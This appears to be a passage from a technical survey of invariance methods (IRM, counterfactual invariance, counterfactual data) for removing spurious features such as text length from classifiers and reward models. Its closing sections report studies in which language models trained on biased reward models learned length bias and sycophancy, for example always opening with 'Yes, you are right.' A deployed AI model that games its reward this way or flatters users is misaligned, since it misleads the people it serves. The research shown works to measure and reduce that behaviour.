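EIIL succeeds in the first column because the ERM model relies on colour, which is the shortcut there. The ERM model also relies on colour in the second column, but there colour is the feature to keep, and EIIL discards it.

How the data are split can determine which feature looks invariant. If the images are grouped by whether their colour matches the label, shape matches the label 75% of the time in both groups and so looks invariant. If they are grouped by whether their shape matches the label, colour looks invariant because it matches 85% of the time in both groups. For toxic comments, an ERM filter that relied mainly on insults would produce groups in which insults looked like the shortcut and comment length might look reliable.

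Lin and colleagues propose using extra information about each example, such as its date or location. One part of their method uses this information to find the split of the data in which the current representation looks least invariant, and another part changes the representation to make it invariant under that split. They give conditions under which this identifies the invariant features, and show that it fails when those conditions do not hold. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (2025) is more cautious. It uses the existence of an invariant representation as motivation, but proves error guarantees that do not depend on one existing.

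Comments usually come with a date and site name. A search for the split that most disturbs the filter's predictions could find the month when a site introduced a character limit, which would expose length as a spurious feature. It could just as easily find the month when the site gave its raters new guidelines, and the filter would then stop using insults as a feature.

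## What happens when invariance methods are trained on text

Some researchers who train invariance methods on text use existing sources, such as websites, reviewers or genres, as environments. Others build environments so that a feature they already suspect is spurious predicts the label better in one environment than in another. Most of the clear successes have come from built environments, including a 2026 study in which a classifier trained with IRM largely stopped using text length.

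### Environments as researchers find them

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets for testing how well models perform when the data change between training and use. Three contain text or code.

| Dataset and task | Environments | Measure | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon: predict a review's star rating | 5,008 reviewers | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 53.8% | 52.4% |
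| Py150: complete Python code | Over 5,300 code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| CivilComments: detect toxicity | Comments grouped by the identities they mention | Accuracy in the worst group | 56.0% | 66.3% |

IRM also scored below ERM on all six other datasets where the researchers tried it. A shortage of environments can't explain the Amazon result, since the reviewers far outnumbered the 768 dimensions of a DistilBERT embedding. One possible reason is that reviewers use the stars differently. In the sample reviews, one person gives five stars to shoes whose colour fades quickly, and another gives four to a product that works well but tilts forward. If standards vary this much, even the features that should count have no stable relationship with the label.

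The exception, CivilComments, provides little evidence about invariance. The WILDS researchers attribute IRM's gain there to a detail of their implementation that showed the model more comments from the minority group. Later results make this explanation plausible. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) reports worst-group accuracy of 63.7% for ERM, 73.3% for simple resampling, and 74.0% for its new method, which penalizes the classifier for relying on differences between groups within a class. Its main comparison on text does not include IRM. Ravuru and Srivastava match an earlier method's 70.1% by retraining only the classifier's last layer on balanced groups, which they form automatically from the shortcuts their system detects.

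In *Invariant Language Modeling*, Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021) applied the game version of IRM to models that predict missing words. Each environment's classifier is an output layer on a shared language model, and each turn updates one of these layers together with the shared model. In one experiment, they trained on 11 of the 20 sources in the Pile, a large text collection that includes film subtitles, scientific papers and news, and tested on the other nine.

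Perplexity falls as a model gives the correct words higher probability. On the new sources, DistilBERT's perplexity was 31.5 after ordinary training and 30.3 after invariant training. On the training sources, it was 26.0 and 20.3, respectively. An invariance method would normally sacrifice some performance on familiar sources, so the larger improvement there probably had another cause. Having several output layers seems to be part of it. A version that averaged the layers without training them in turn had a perplexity of 22.3 on the training sources and 32.8 on the new ones. The difference between 32.8 and 30.3 is better evidence that the invariant training itself helped.

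The model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, rose only slightly, from 72.1 to 72.5. Peyrard and colleagues concluded that the Pile's sources were not the best environments for those tasks.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, studied a toxicity filter for language model output. Users' prompts determine what the model writes, so the filter has to work on text unlike its training data. They fine-tuned BERT on news-site comments and tested it on GPT-3 output newly labeled by humans.

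They had no obvious environments, so they tried several ways of splitting the comments, including by date and by the number of identity groups mentioned. They also proposed EVIAN, which corrupts each comment so that, ideally, only spurious information remains, for example by scrambling the words or keeping only the metadata. A second model predicts toxicity from the corrupted version, and comments with similar predictions form an environment.

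When the researchers chose the penalty strength using only training data, none of the three invariance methods significantly outperformed ERM. When they chose it using a sample of GPT-3's output, one combination, V-REx with environments based on metadata, did much better on one of the two sets of prompts, reducing the loss from 1.02 to 0.69. But a filter that gave every text a 50% chance of being toxic would also have a loss of 0.69, so much of the improvement probably came from making wrong predictions less confident. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts a filter catches with the share of texts it flags that are toxic, rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 and varied widely between runs.

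### Environments built around a known shortcut

Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*, made their experiments gradually more realistic. The first used a toy version of language inference in which the premise and hypothesis are single letters, and the premise entails the hypothesis if the letters match. An extra letter added to the hypothesis agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but never in the test set. ERM got every test item wrong, and IRM got every one right.

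Next they fine-tuned BERT on SNLI, placing a marker at the start of each hypothesis. The marker indicated the correct label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

| How often the marker was right in the test | BERT trained without markers | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90.0% | 93.5% | 92.3% |
| 33% | 89.3% | 85.2% | 87.2% |
| 0% | 88.9% | 79.2% | 83.5% |

When the marker was always wrong, IRM recovered a little under half of the accuracy that ERM had lost. ERM did much better than in the toy test because the sentences predicted the label better than the marker did. Both methods' accuracy changes almost linearly with the marker's reliability, so IRM would be more accurate than ERM if the marker were right less than about 63% of the time.

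Researchers cannot insert or remove natural cues at will, so Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model on the cue alone, for example on hypotheses without their premises. They sorted the SNLI items by whether this model was confidently right, confidently wrong or unsure, and mixed the first two groups in different proportions to create the environments.

IRM was slightly more accurate than ERM on items where the hypothesis was misleading (65.1% vs. 62.6%), but less accurate on items where it was helpful (91.4% vs. 97.4%). Across all items with a cue, IRM would therefore be more accurate than ERM only if the cue misled in more than about 71% of them. Annotators also disagreed more often about the misleading items, which limits how well any method could do on them.

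On MultiNLI items where word overlap is misleading, the average F1 score rose from 62.7 with ERM to 64.1 with IRM, a gain smaller than the typical variation between IRM runs. The gain came from entailments whose sentences shared few words. IRM did slightly worse than ERM on non-entailed pairs that shared many words, the kind that HANS tests, and it also did worse on HANS itself.

IRM became less stable and tended to lose its advantage when Dranker and colleagues reduced the amount of data, the strength of the cue or the number of items containing it. In some runs on natural cues, accuracy fell to near chance.

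According to Grunenwald and colleagues, the 2021 work also found limited benefits when MultiNLI's natural genres served as the environments. That would make sense if crowd workers had the same writing habits in every genre. Negation would then indicate contradiction equally well in fiction and in government reports, so IRM would not penalize relying on it.

Peyrard and colleagues also did better with environments they designed. To reduce gender bias, they used a collection of Wikipedia text as one environment and a second set of articles with the gendered words swapped as the other. They then hid a gendered word in each test sentence and compared the scores $s_f$ and $s_m$ that the model gave to the female and male versions:

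$$\text{bias} = 1 - H_2\!\left(\frac{s_f}{s_f+s_m}\right)$$

Here $H_2$ is the entropy of a two-way choice in bits, so the bias is 0 when the scores are equal and 1 when the model gives all the probability to one gender. Ordinary training removed most of the bias only when the two environments were about the same size. Invariant training did as well when the swapped environment was a tenth the size of the original, without increasing overall perplexity. This is useful when producing a balanced dataset is impractical, although the researchers had to know which words to swap.

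In another test, half the training articles were clean Wikipedia text and the other half were full web pages with their HTML code. On clean articles, DistilBERT's perplexity was 4.71 after ordinary training and 4.43 after invariant training. It was 14.43 before any extra training, so the choice of method mattered much less than the extra training itself.

A shortcut can be too strong for invariance training to overcome, even when it is known. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3 to add grammatical mistakes to toxic comments in training and to harmless comments in the test set. With environments based on the number of mistakes, V-REx reached 16% accuracy and ERM 6%, both far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

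Researchers working with larger language models also have to design environments. Cheng et al. developed an invariance method for LoRA, a technique that fine-tunes a language model by training a small number of added weights. They built sets of reasoning problems with the same logical structure because existing datasets do not group problems that way.

### Three ways to create a shortcut

Grunenwald and colleagues asked whether the source of a shortcut affects how well IRM rejects it. They used three balanced datasets: 100,000 Amazon book reviews (helpful or unhelpful), 127,600 AG News articles in four topics, and 87,533 IMDB film descriptions (thriller or romance). They created shortcuts in each dataset in three ways.

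| Source of the shortcut | How they created it | Training environments | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label | Insert a class-specific word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words such as "the" and "of" | The word matches the label 70% or 90% of the time | It never matches |
| Confounding | Let a hidden variable influence both the label and an inserted word | The word misreports the variable 1% or 10% of the time | It always misreports it |
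| Selection | Keep more of the examples that fit a chosen pattern | 70% or 90% fit the pattern | None fit |

ERM and IRMv1 both trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, so differences in accuracy come from the training objective and not from changes to the embedding. The table gives average accuracies over three runs.

| Shortcut | Dataset | Training conditions, ERM | Training conditions, IRM | Reversed test, ERM | Reversed test, IRM |
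|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
| Label | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounding | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounding | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounding | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
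| Selection | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

IRM was 6.9 to 58.1 points more accurate than ERM in all nine reversed tests, but 2.2 to 11.7 points less accurate in all nine tests under training conditions. The gains on IMDB, an anti-causal task, depended on constant class proportions.

The largest gains involved shortcuts that came from the label. The researchers flipped 20% of the training labels before inserting the shortcut words, so a classifier that predicted every original label correctly would match only 80% of the training labels. The inserted word also matched 80% of them on average, so a classifier could do about as well in training by relying on that word alone.

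The confounding results are less reliable. In separate runs comparing penalty strengths, ERM had higher out-of-distribution accuracy than IRM on all three datasets when the shortcut came from confounding, at every penalty strength and level of label noise. On AG News with 20% of labels flipped, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM 77.0% at the penalty strength used in the main experiment. Grunenwald and colleagues nevertheless write that IRM consistently outperformed ERM in these runs, and they do not explain why the results differ so much from the main ones.

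They also chose the penalty strength, $\lambda=100$, by oracle selection, using the out-of-distribution accuracies from these runs. The choice mattered little for label-based shortcuts in noisy data. On IMDB with 20% of labels flipped, the four strengths gave accuracies between 68.5% and 74.1%, compared with 14.9% for ERM.

### Small differences and noisy labels

Grunenwald and colleagues then varied how much the training environments differed while keeping the shortcut's average reliability fixed. If the environments are identical, the penalty has no differences to detect and IRM behaves like ERM. A small difference was often enough for IRM to start discarding the shortcut, and larger differences generally helped more.

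A simplified classifier that uses only the inserted word shows why. Suppose the word matches the label in a share $0.85-\Delta/2$ of texts in one environment and $0.85+\Delta/2$ in the other. ERM gives the word a score of $c=\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$, with the sign depending on which class it indicates. The gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is then $c\Delta/2$ in one environment and $-c\Delta/2$ in the other, so each environment contributes a penalty of

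$$\lambda\,\frac{c^2\Delta^2}{4}$$

With $\lambda=100$, the penalty term is 0.03 when the environments differ by 2 percentage points and 3.0 when they differ by 20. The classifier's ordinary loss is about 0.42 in both cases. A small difference therefore has some influence on training, but a difference ten times larger makes the penalty a hundred times larger.

The researchers also varied the share of training labels that were flipped. Flipping labels makes the text a less reliable predictor of the label than the shortcut. The next table shows accuracy on the reversed test for shortcuts based on the label, from the runs that compared penalty strengths.

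| Labels flipped | Amazon, ERM | Amazon, IRM | AG News, ERM | AG News, IRM | IMDB, ERM | IMDB, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 41.2% | 67.6% | 80.7% | 73.3% | 51.6% | 68.5% |
| 10% | 24.8% | 67.1% | 64.5% | 78.2% | 35.0% | 71.6% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 67.2% | 41.0% | 80.2% | 14.9% | 73.3% |
| 25% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 30.9% | 80.5% | 7.5% | 73.8% |

ERM's accuracy fell steeply as the noise increased, while IRM's stayed level or rose. On AG News without noise, ERM was more accurate than IRM. With a weaker penalty, IRM matched ERM there, so a penalty that suits noisy data may be too strong for clean data. Much of IRM's advantage in the main experiment depended on labels the researchers had deliberately corrupted.

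### When the link between length and label varies

In the selection experiments on AG News and IMDB, the shortcut was text length. The researchers divided the AG News articles into four length bands and assigned one to each topic, from the shortest for world news to the longest for science and technology. In the IMDB data, they left out medium-length descriptions and favoured long romances and short thrillers, so a long description was a romance 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. In the test data, every long description was a thriller.

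Replacing ERM with IRM raised accuracy on the reversed test from 75.6% to 83.6% on AG News and from 20.9% to 70.1% on IMDB. If the AG News validation articles had the same average mix of typical and atypical lengths as the training data, ERM correctly classified about 97% of articles of typical length and 76% of the test articles, whose lengths were atypical. IRM correctly classified about 89% and 84%. The gap fell from 21 points to about 6, so IRM seems to have removed most, but not all, of the classifier's reliance on length.

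Label noise probably explains part of the much larger gain on IMDB. In the runs that compared penalty strengths, ERM's accuracy on the reversed IMDB test was 54.2% with clean labels and 20.0% with 20% of the labels flipped. ERM's main result on IMDB, 20.9%, is close to the figure for noisy labels, while on AG News its main result is close to the figure for clean labels.

In the 2020 toxicity experiment, by contrast, IRM may have relied on length. Both studies trained a linear classifier on top of a frozen language model with the same IRMv1 penalty, but they differed in what they varied between environments.

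| | Toxicity experiment | AG News and IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| What varied between training environments | How often toxic comments mentioned a group | How often length matched the topic or genre |
| Relationship between length and label | The same in both, if length is independent of the mention given the label | 70% agreement in one, 90% in the other |
| What IRM did with length | Possibly kept it as an invariant feature | Mostly discarded it |

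How Grunenwald and colleagues built the environments therefore determined whether length looked stable. If they had kept the link between length and genre at 80% in both environments and varied the inserted words instead, IRM would not have penalized the use of length.

### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested shortcuts that already carry meaning in ordinary text. They used Bias in Bios, a collection of about 397,000 short biographies labelled by profession and gender. They paired a mostly male profession with a mostly female one and used the classifier to tell them apart. Names and pronouns usually revealed gender, although the biographies did not state it as a separate feature.

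In one training environment, 99% of the biographies described someone of their profession's majority gender, and in the other, 80% did. Every test biography described someone of the minority gender. The researchers also flipped a quarter of the training labels, because vocabulary would otherwise have predicted most professions better than gender did.

| Pairs of professions | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
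| Five similar pairs, such as physician and nurse | 28.3% | 72.3% |
| Five dissimilar pairs, such as rapper and nurse | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| All ten pairs | 43.35% | 78.78% |

IRM improved accuracy for every pair of professions, but still left it below chance for attorneys and paralegals, the most similar pair, where it rose from 8.4% to 47.1%. The association between gender and profession was natural, but the researchers chose its strength in each environment by resampling the biographies.

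The final test used the film reviews from Eshuijs and colleagues, which have actors' names planted in them. The names appeared in 5% of the training reviews. Morgan Freeman's name indicated a positive review and Adam Sandler's a negative one, always in one environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows how far accuracy fell when a test review contained a misleading name. A negative number means accuracy rose.

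| Penalty strength | Overall test accuracy | Fall on negative reviews | Fall on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 73.9% | 22.1 points | 15.1 points |
| 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

A weak penalty made the classifier less sensitive to the names without reducing its overall accuracy. The strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and reversed the response to positive reviews, so adding Sandler's name made the classifier more likely to label them correctly. Averaging the last two columns hides this reversal. At a strength of 100, the average fall is 4.9 points, but the average effect ignoring direction is 10 points. By that measure, a strength of 75 worked better, with an average effect of about 6 points.

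Grunenwald and colleagues suggest that DistilBERT may already have had unequal associations with the two actors. A single penalty could then remove one association while overcorrecting the other.

The best strength also depended on how common the names were. When they appeared in 25% of training reviews, a strength of 50 raised overall accuracy from 71.7% to 72.8% and cut the average fall from 29 points to 11.5. A developer would have to choose the strength without knowing how common such names would be in new reviews, or which label they would go with.

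### Milder changes and fine-tuned models

A complete reversal favours IRM more than most real changes would. If length became unrelated to topic on AG News, about a quarter of articles would still fall in their topic's assigned length band. Combining the estimated accuracies for articles inside and outside their band gives about 81% for ERM and 85% for IRM, so IRM's advantage would be about 4 points instead of 8. ERM would be more accurate than IRM if more than about half the articles fell in their topic's band.

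The frozen language model is a larger limitation, because many developers fine-tune theirs. With cross-entropy loss and labels of 0 or 1, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}^e[(p-y)\,s]$$

where $s$ is the classifier's score and $p$ the resulting probability. If a model memorizes its training data, $p$ is almost equal to $y$ for every text. The gradient is then close to zero in every environment, even if the model uses a shortcut on new texts. A linear layer with 768 weights cannot memorize 70,000 film descriptions with a fifth of their labels flipped, but the 66 million weights of DistilBERT might be able to.

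In *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, Yoshida and Slavakis (2025) argue that this kind of excess capacity and a lack of diversity between environments weaken many IRM penalties. They note that IRM often fails to outperform well-tuned ERM. To address these weaknesses, they add synthetic differences between environments to the penalty. This method outperformed other versions of IRM in their experiments.

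Excess capacity could help explain why Dranker and colleagues found such small gains with a fine-tuned BERT, but their tests also differed from those of Grunenwald and colleagues in other ways. Dranker and colleagues did not flip the SNLI labels, and some of their shortcuts were natural writing habits, which are harder to isolate than an inserted word. Fine-tuning DistilBERT on the same nine shortcuts would distinguish between these explanations. Grunenwald and colleagues leave that for future work, along with tests on naturally occurring environments.

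## Changing the text: counterfactual invariance and tests that control length

An invariance method can reject length only if the relationship between length and label varies across the training environments. A developer who already suspects that length is a spurious feature doesn't need this variation. They can specify that length should not affect the prediction, then change the length of test texts to see whether the prediction changes, or add a penalty that discourages the classifier from using length. The penalty needs data from only one environment, as long as the data include each text's length.

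### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch and colleagues call the named aspect $Z$ and write $X(z)$ for the text that would have resulted if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'$$

Nobody can check counterfactual invariance directly, because each review exists in only one version. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive a condition that researchers can test on ordinary data. A counterfactually invariant classifier can use only the part of the text that $Z$ does not influence, and the causal structure of the task determines how that part relates to $Z$ in the data.

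| Task and source of the association between $Y$ and $Z$ | Condition the classifier must meet |
|---|---|
| Causal, confounding only | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
| Causal, selection only, purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| Anti-causal | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

In the first row, scores must have the same distribution across values of $Z$, such as positive and negative reviews. This condition is too strict for an anti-causal task. The label shapes the text and is also associated with $Z$, so even a classifier that ignores $Z$ will give different scores to the two groups. The score distributions need to match only among texts with the same label.

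Fairness researchers call the first condition demographic parity and the second equalized odds. The toxicity experiment measured both. It created the correlation by selecting comments, so equalized odds was the right measure if the association was purely spurious and came only from selection.

To enforce a condition, Veitch and colleagues add a penalty based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. For a $Z$ with two values, the penalties are

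$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\ P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\ P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

### Why the penalty must match the task

Suppose a classifier has to recognize reviews of clothing, which is an anti-causal task. Half the reviews are about clothing and half are positive, but 30% of the positive reviews are about clothing, compared with 70% of the negative ones. A perfect classifier that ignores sentiment will reproduce those percentages, so it will have a large marginal penalty even though its conditional penalty is zero.

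A classifier can bring the marginal penalty down to zero in two ways. It can give every review the same score, which makes it right half the time. Or it can label equal shares of positive and negative reviews as clothing, which allows up to 80% accuracy, but only if it treats the two kinds of review differently. The penalty then rewards the use of sentiment, which it was supposed to prevent.

In a causal task, the conditional penalty can penalize a classifier that uses only causal features. Suppose a review gets many helpfulness votes either because it is informative or because generous book buyers read it, and that book buyers also write more upbeat reviews. Among reviews with many votes, the uninformative ones mostly got their votes from book buyers, so they tend to be upbeat. Informativeness and sentiment are then related among reviews with the same label, even if they are unrelated overall.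 The penalty would therefore apply to a classifier that used only informativeness.

Even the matching penalty can discard useful information. Veitch and colleagues assume that the part of the text not influenced by $Z$ is statistically independent of it, but acknowledge that a common cause can break this assumption. This is likely when $Z$ is length. If heated arguments produce both long comments and insults, a filter that found every insult would flag a larger share of long comments than of short ones. The marginal penalty would push the filter to miss insults in long comments or to flag harmless short ones.

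### A condition that is necessary but not sufficient

A classifier can meet the condition and still depend on $Z$. For example, a filter might flag only long comments about politics and short comments about sport. If the comments of each length are half about politics and half about sport, the filter flags half of the long comments and half of the short ones, so its marginal penalty is zero. But changing any comment from short to long, or from long to short, reverses the filter's prediction.

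Veitch and colleagues regard this gap as a basic limit of data that has only one version of each text. The condition describes groups of texts, whereas counterfactual invariance is about each individual text. Gaps also arise when some values of $Z$ never occur in training, or when the causal graph omits a common cause of $Z$ and the text.

Counterfactual invariance provides a guarantee about new environments if the class proportions and causal relationships stay fixed and only the spurious association changes. In an anti-causal task, the counterfactually invariant classifier that performs best on the training data also performs best among such classifiers in the new environment. Causal tasks need further assumptions, including that the association is purely spurious. If the association is purely spurious and every value of $Z$ occurs with more than one label, the best counterfactually invariant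 classifier also has the lowest worst-case loss of any classifier. Otherwise, the classifier may ignore information that would help in every environment, such as the extra detail that enthusiastic reviewers provide.

### Testing the penalties on text

Veitch and colleagues first planted a signal in Amazon clothing reviews. They flipped a coin for each review and changed common words to match, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" in half of them. In the training data, the coin agreed with the review's rating 30% of the time. They then fine-tuned BERT to predict the rating and tested it on the same reviews with the coin reversed. The task is anti-causal, so the conditional penalty matches it. With that penalty, the predicted label changed for as few as 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. A marginal penalty strong enough to reduce the conditional MMD made the classifier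 much less accurate.

They also used the two natural datasets described earlier, one labeled by helpfulness votes and the other by the tag "Clothing". Here $Z$ was sentiment, and they tested the classifiers by replacing positive adjectives with negative ones and vice versa. On both datasets, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to these swaps. The marginal penalty made the clothing classifier more sensitive to them, as the example with 30% and 70% would suggest.

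When the association between sentiment and label was reversed, classifiers trained the ordinary way performed badly, with accuracy below chance on the most strongly reversed helpfulness data. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty performed much better on reversed data but were somewhat less accurate when the association was the same as in training.

To control the association between sentiment and the label in the helpfulness data, the researchers used different vote thresholds for positive and negative reviews. This made sentiment a direct cause of the label. The penalty still reduced the classifier's reliance on sentiment, so it can work on a feature that causes the label as well as on one that is only confounded with it.

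The last test used MultiNLI, with $Z$ indicating whether the hypothesis contained a negation word. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group while reducing overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve worst-group accuracy. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, so accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

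### Revising the training texts

Researchers can add counterfactual versions of the texts to the training data instead of penalizing the classifier. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) describes how Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton did this with about 2,500 film reviews. Crowd workers changed each review as little as possible so that a positive one became negative or the reverse. When a classifier is trained on both versions, most of the wording appears equally often with either label, so only the words that the workers changed help predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues found that this training made a classifier less sensitive to spurious correlations.

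Wang and Culotta automated the revisions. Their example is the sentence "This was a free book that sounded boring to me." In Kindle reviews, "free" predicts a negative verdict because it often appears in complaints. To find causal words, they removed each strongly predictive word from its sentence and looked for a nearly identical context, also with a strongly predictive word removed, that had the opposite label. They treated the word as causal if the similarity score exceeded 0.95. They then replaced the causal words with antonyms and reversed the label, so "boring" could become "interesting" while "free" stayed in place.

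An ordinary logistic regression was 10 to 37 percentage points less accurate on reviews that people had revised than on the originals. Adding the automatic revisions to its training data raised accuracy by 12 to 25 points. When a person supplied the causal words, about 50 were enough to match the accuracy of a model trained on 1,700 human revisions.

Such revisions may also weaken a correlation with length, even if nobody has identified length as a spurious feature. When swapping one word for another reverses the label, both versions have the same number of words, so a classifier cannot use length to tell them apart. The method works less well when the label does not depend on single words with clear antonyms.

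Veitch and colleagues are cautious about revised data because good revisions are hard to obtain for many tasks and classifiers may not generalize from them. They cite a 2020 study by Huang, Liu and Bowman, who found that adding revised examples to SNLI's training data did not improve generalization.

A rewrite can also change more than intended, so Reber and colleagues rewrite each text twice. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that it no longer began with a vowel. In one review, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score from a reward model rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The score stayed there after a second rewrite restored the vowel, so the increase had come from correcting the typos.

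### Removing features from the embedding

In *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, Zhou and Zhu (2025) edit a text's vector rather than the text itself. They first fine-tune BERT with an added penalty that reduces correlations between the features in its last layer. Then they freeze everything except the final weights. For each text, they delete one feature at a time, compare the predictions with and without it, and retrain those weights to favour features that seem both necessary and sufficient for the label.

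They also give more weight to texts that the first-stage model misclassified. No one has to name the shortcut, but this approach assumes that the model's mistakes reveal one, as do the methods that infer environments from a model's errors.

The table compares the method's accuracy in the worst group with that of ordinary training and the better of two earlier methods that also work without group labels.

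| Dataset | Shortcut | ERM | Better earlier method | Zhou and Zhu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Mentions of identity groups | 57.4% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 67.9% | 73.4% | 75.2% |
| Yelp reviews | Style of Shakespeare or Hemingway | 85.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% |
| Beer reviews | Comments on aroma or appearance | 90.0% | 92.0% | 93.0% |

The improvements over the earlier methods are between one and three points, and Zhou and Zhu ran each experiment only once. On the Yelp data, selecting causal features raised accuracy by 0.8 points when used alone, and reducing the correlations between features raised it by 1.6. The full gain of 3.7 points required both steps and the reweighting.

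Calling the selected features causal is also problematic because the method measures how removing a feature changes the model's prediction, not how it changes the true label. If the model relies on length, deleting a feature that encodes length will change the prediction, so length will look necessary.

The formula for selecting features is also puzzling. A lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient is

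$$P(\text{label } y \text{ with the feature}) - P(\text{label } y \text{ without it})$$

or zero if the difference is negative. The published version subtracts the probability of any label other than $y$ without the feature. If the model gives $y$ a probability of 90% either way, the feature makes no difference and the bound should be zero, but the published formula gives 0.8. This may be a misprint, but if the code uses the same formula, it favours features that the model can do without.

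### Matching texts by length

A developer can also control length by choosing test texts instead of rewriting them. Suppose every toxic comment in a filter's training data contains an insult and mentions a certain group, while the harmless comments do neither. To find out which feature the filter uses, the developer can test it on insulting comments that don't mention the group and polite comments that do.

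Length can distort the answer. Suppose the filter has learned to flag comments based only on whether they exceed 50 words. If 70% of the polite comments are that long and 40% of the insulting ones are, the filter will seem to rely on the mention. The developer can prevent this by choosing test comments so that both groups have the same distribution of lengths. A filter that uses only length will then flag equal shares of both.

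Matching the test comments by length ensures that a reliance on length cannot be mistaken for a reliance on the mention, but it does not stop the filter from learning to rely on length during training. Other differences also remain, such as how many claims a comment makes, and the developer must leave out comments that have no counterpart of similar length.

### Length in reward models

Much of the recent work on length concerns reward models, which score the answers of a language model. Developers train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same question, in which a person has marked the better one. If the two answers have scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the usual model for the probability that the person prefers the first is

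$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If the reward model gives long answers higher scores, the language model learns to write long answers.

*A Long Way to Go* (2023) balanced the training pairs so that the preferred answer was longer as often as it was shorter. On one dataset this led to shorter answers that evaluators liked better, but on another, scores still correlated strongly with length.

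Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, applied counterfactual invariance instead. They divided answers into 10, 20 or 30 bands by length and penalized differences between the bands in the distribution of the reward model's outputs. The conditional version made these comparisons separately for preferred and rejected answers. They trained 60 language models with this method and 56 with an ordinary reward model, adding an explicit length penalty for most of the 56. At comparable lengths, the first group generally won more often against the model from which both groups were trained.

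A stronger invariance penalty also made the reward model rank shorter answers higher. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in length bias. But length itself would not affect an unbiased model's rankings, so a tendency to rank short answers higher could also mean that the penalty had overcorrected.

Their test of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, shows that the choice of penalty matters. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and at the start of the rejected answer in the rest. After ordinary training, the language model used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test questions. The marginal penalty reduced this to 63%, and the conditional penalty reduced it to 20%. The theory predicts that the conditional penalty will do better here. The researchers placed the phrase at random once they knew which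 answer was preferred, so a score that ignores the phrase is independent of it among preferred answers and among rejected ones, but not overall.

The conditional penalty sometimes did worse than the marginal penalty. In a test on film reviews where the shortcut was a topic such as music or acting, accuracy on reviews without the topic was about 61% with the conditional penalty, 74% with ordinary training and 88% with the marginal penalty.

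### Teaching a reward model with altered answers

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured length bias with the double rewriting method of Reber and colleagues. It used this method to create pairs of answers that differed mainly in length or in one of four other features: list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1% of pairs. Across all five features, they disagreed with the majority of the human judges 39.4% of the time.

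To correct the models, the researchers took training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, added the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original verdict. Fine-tuning on these examples reduced the average disagreement to 32.5%, but the effect varied widely.

| Feature | Change in disagreement with human judges |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
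| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original models did not favour sycophancy or lists more than people did. The design makes overcorrection likely because the answer with the added feature is always the rejected one, which trains the model to penalise the feature rather than ignore it.

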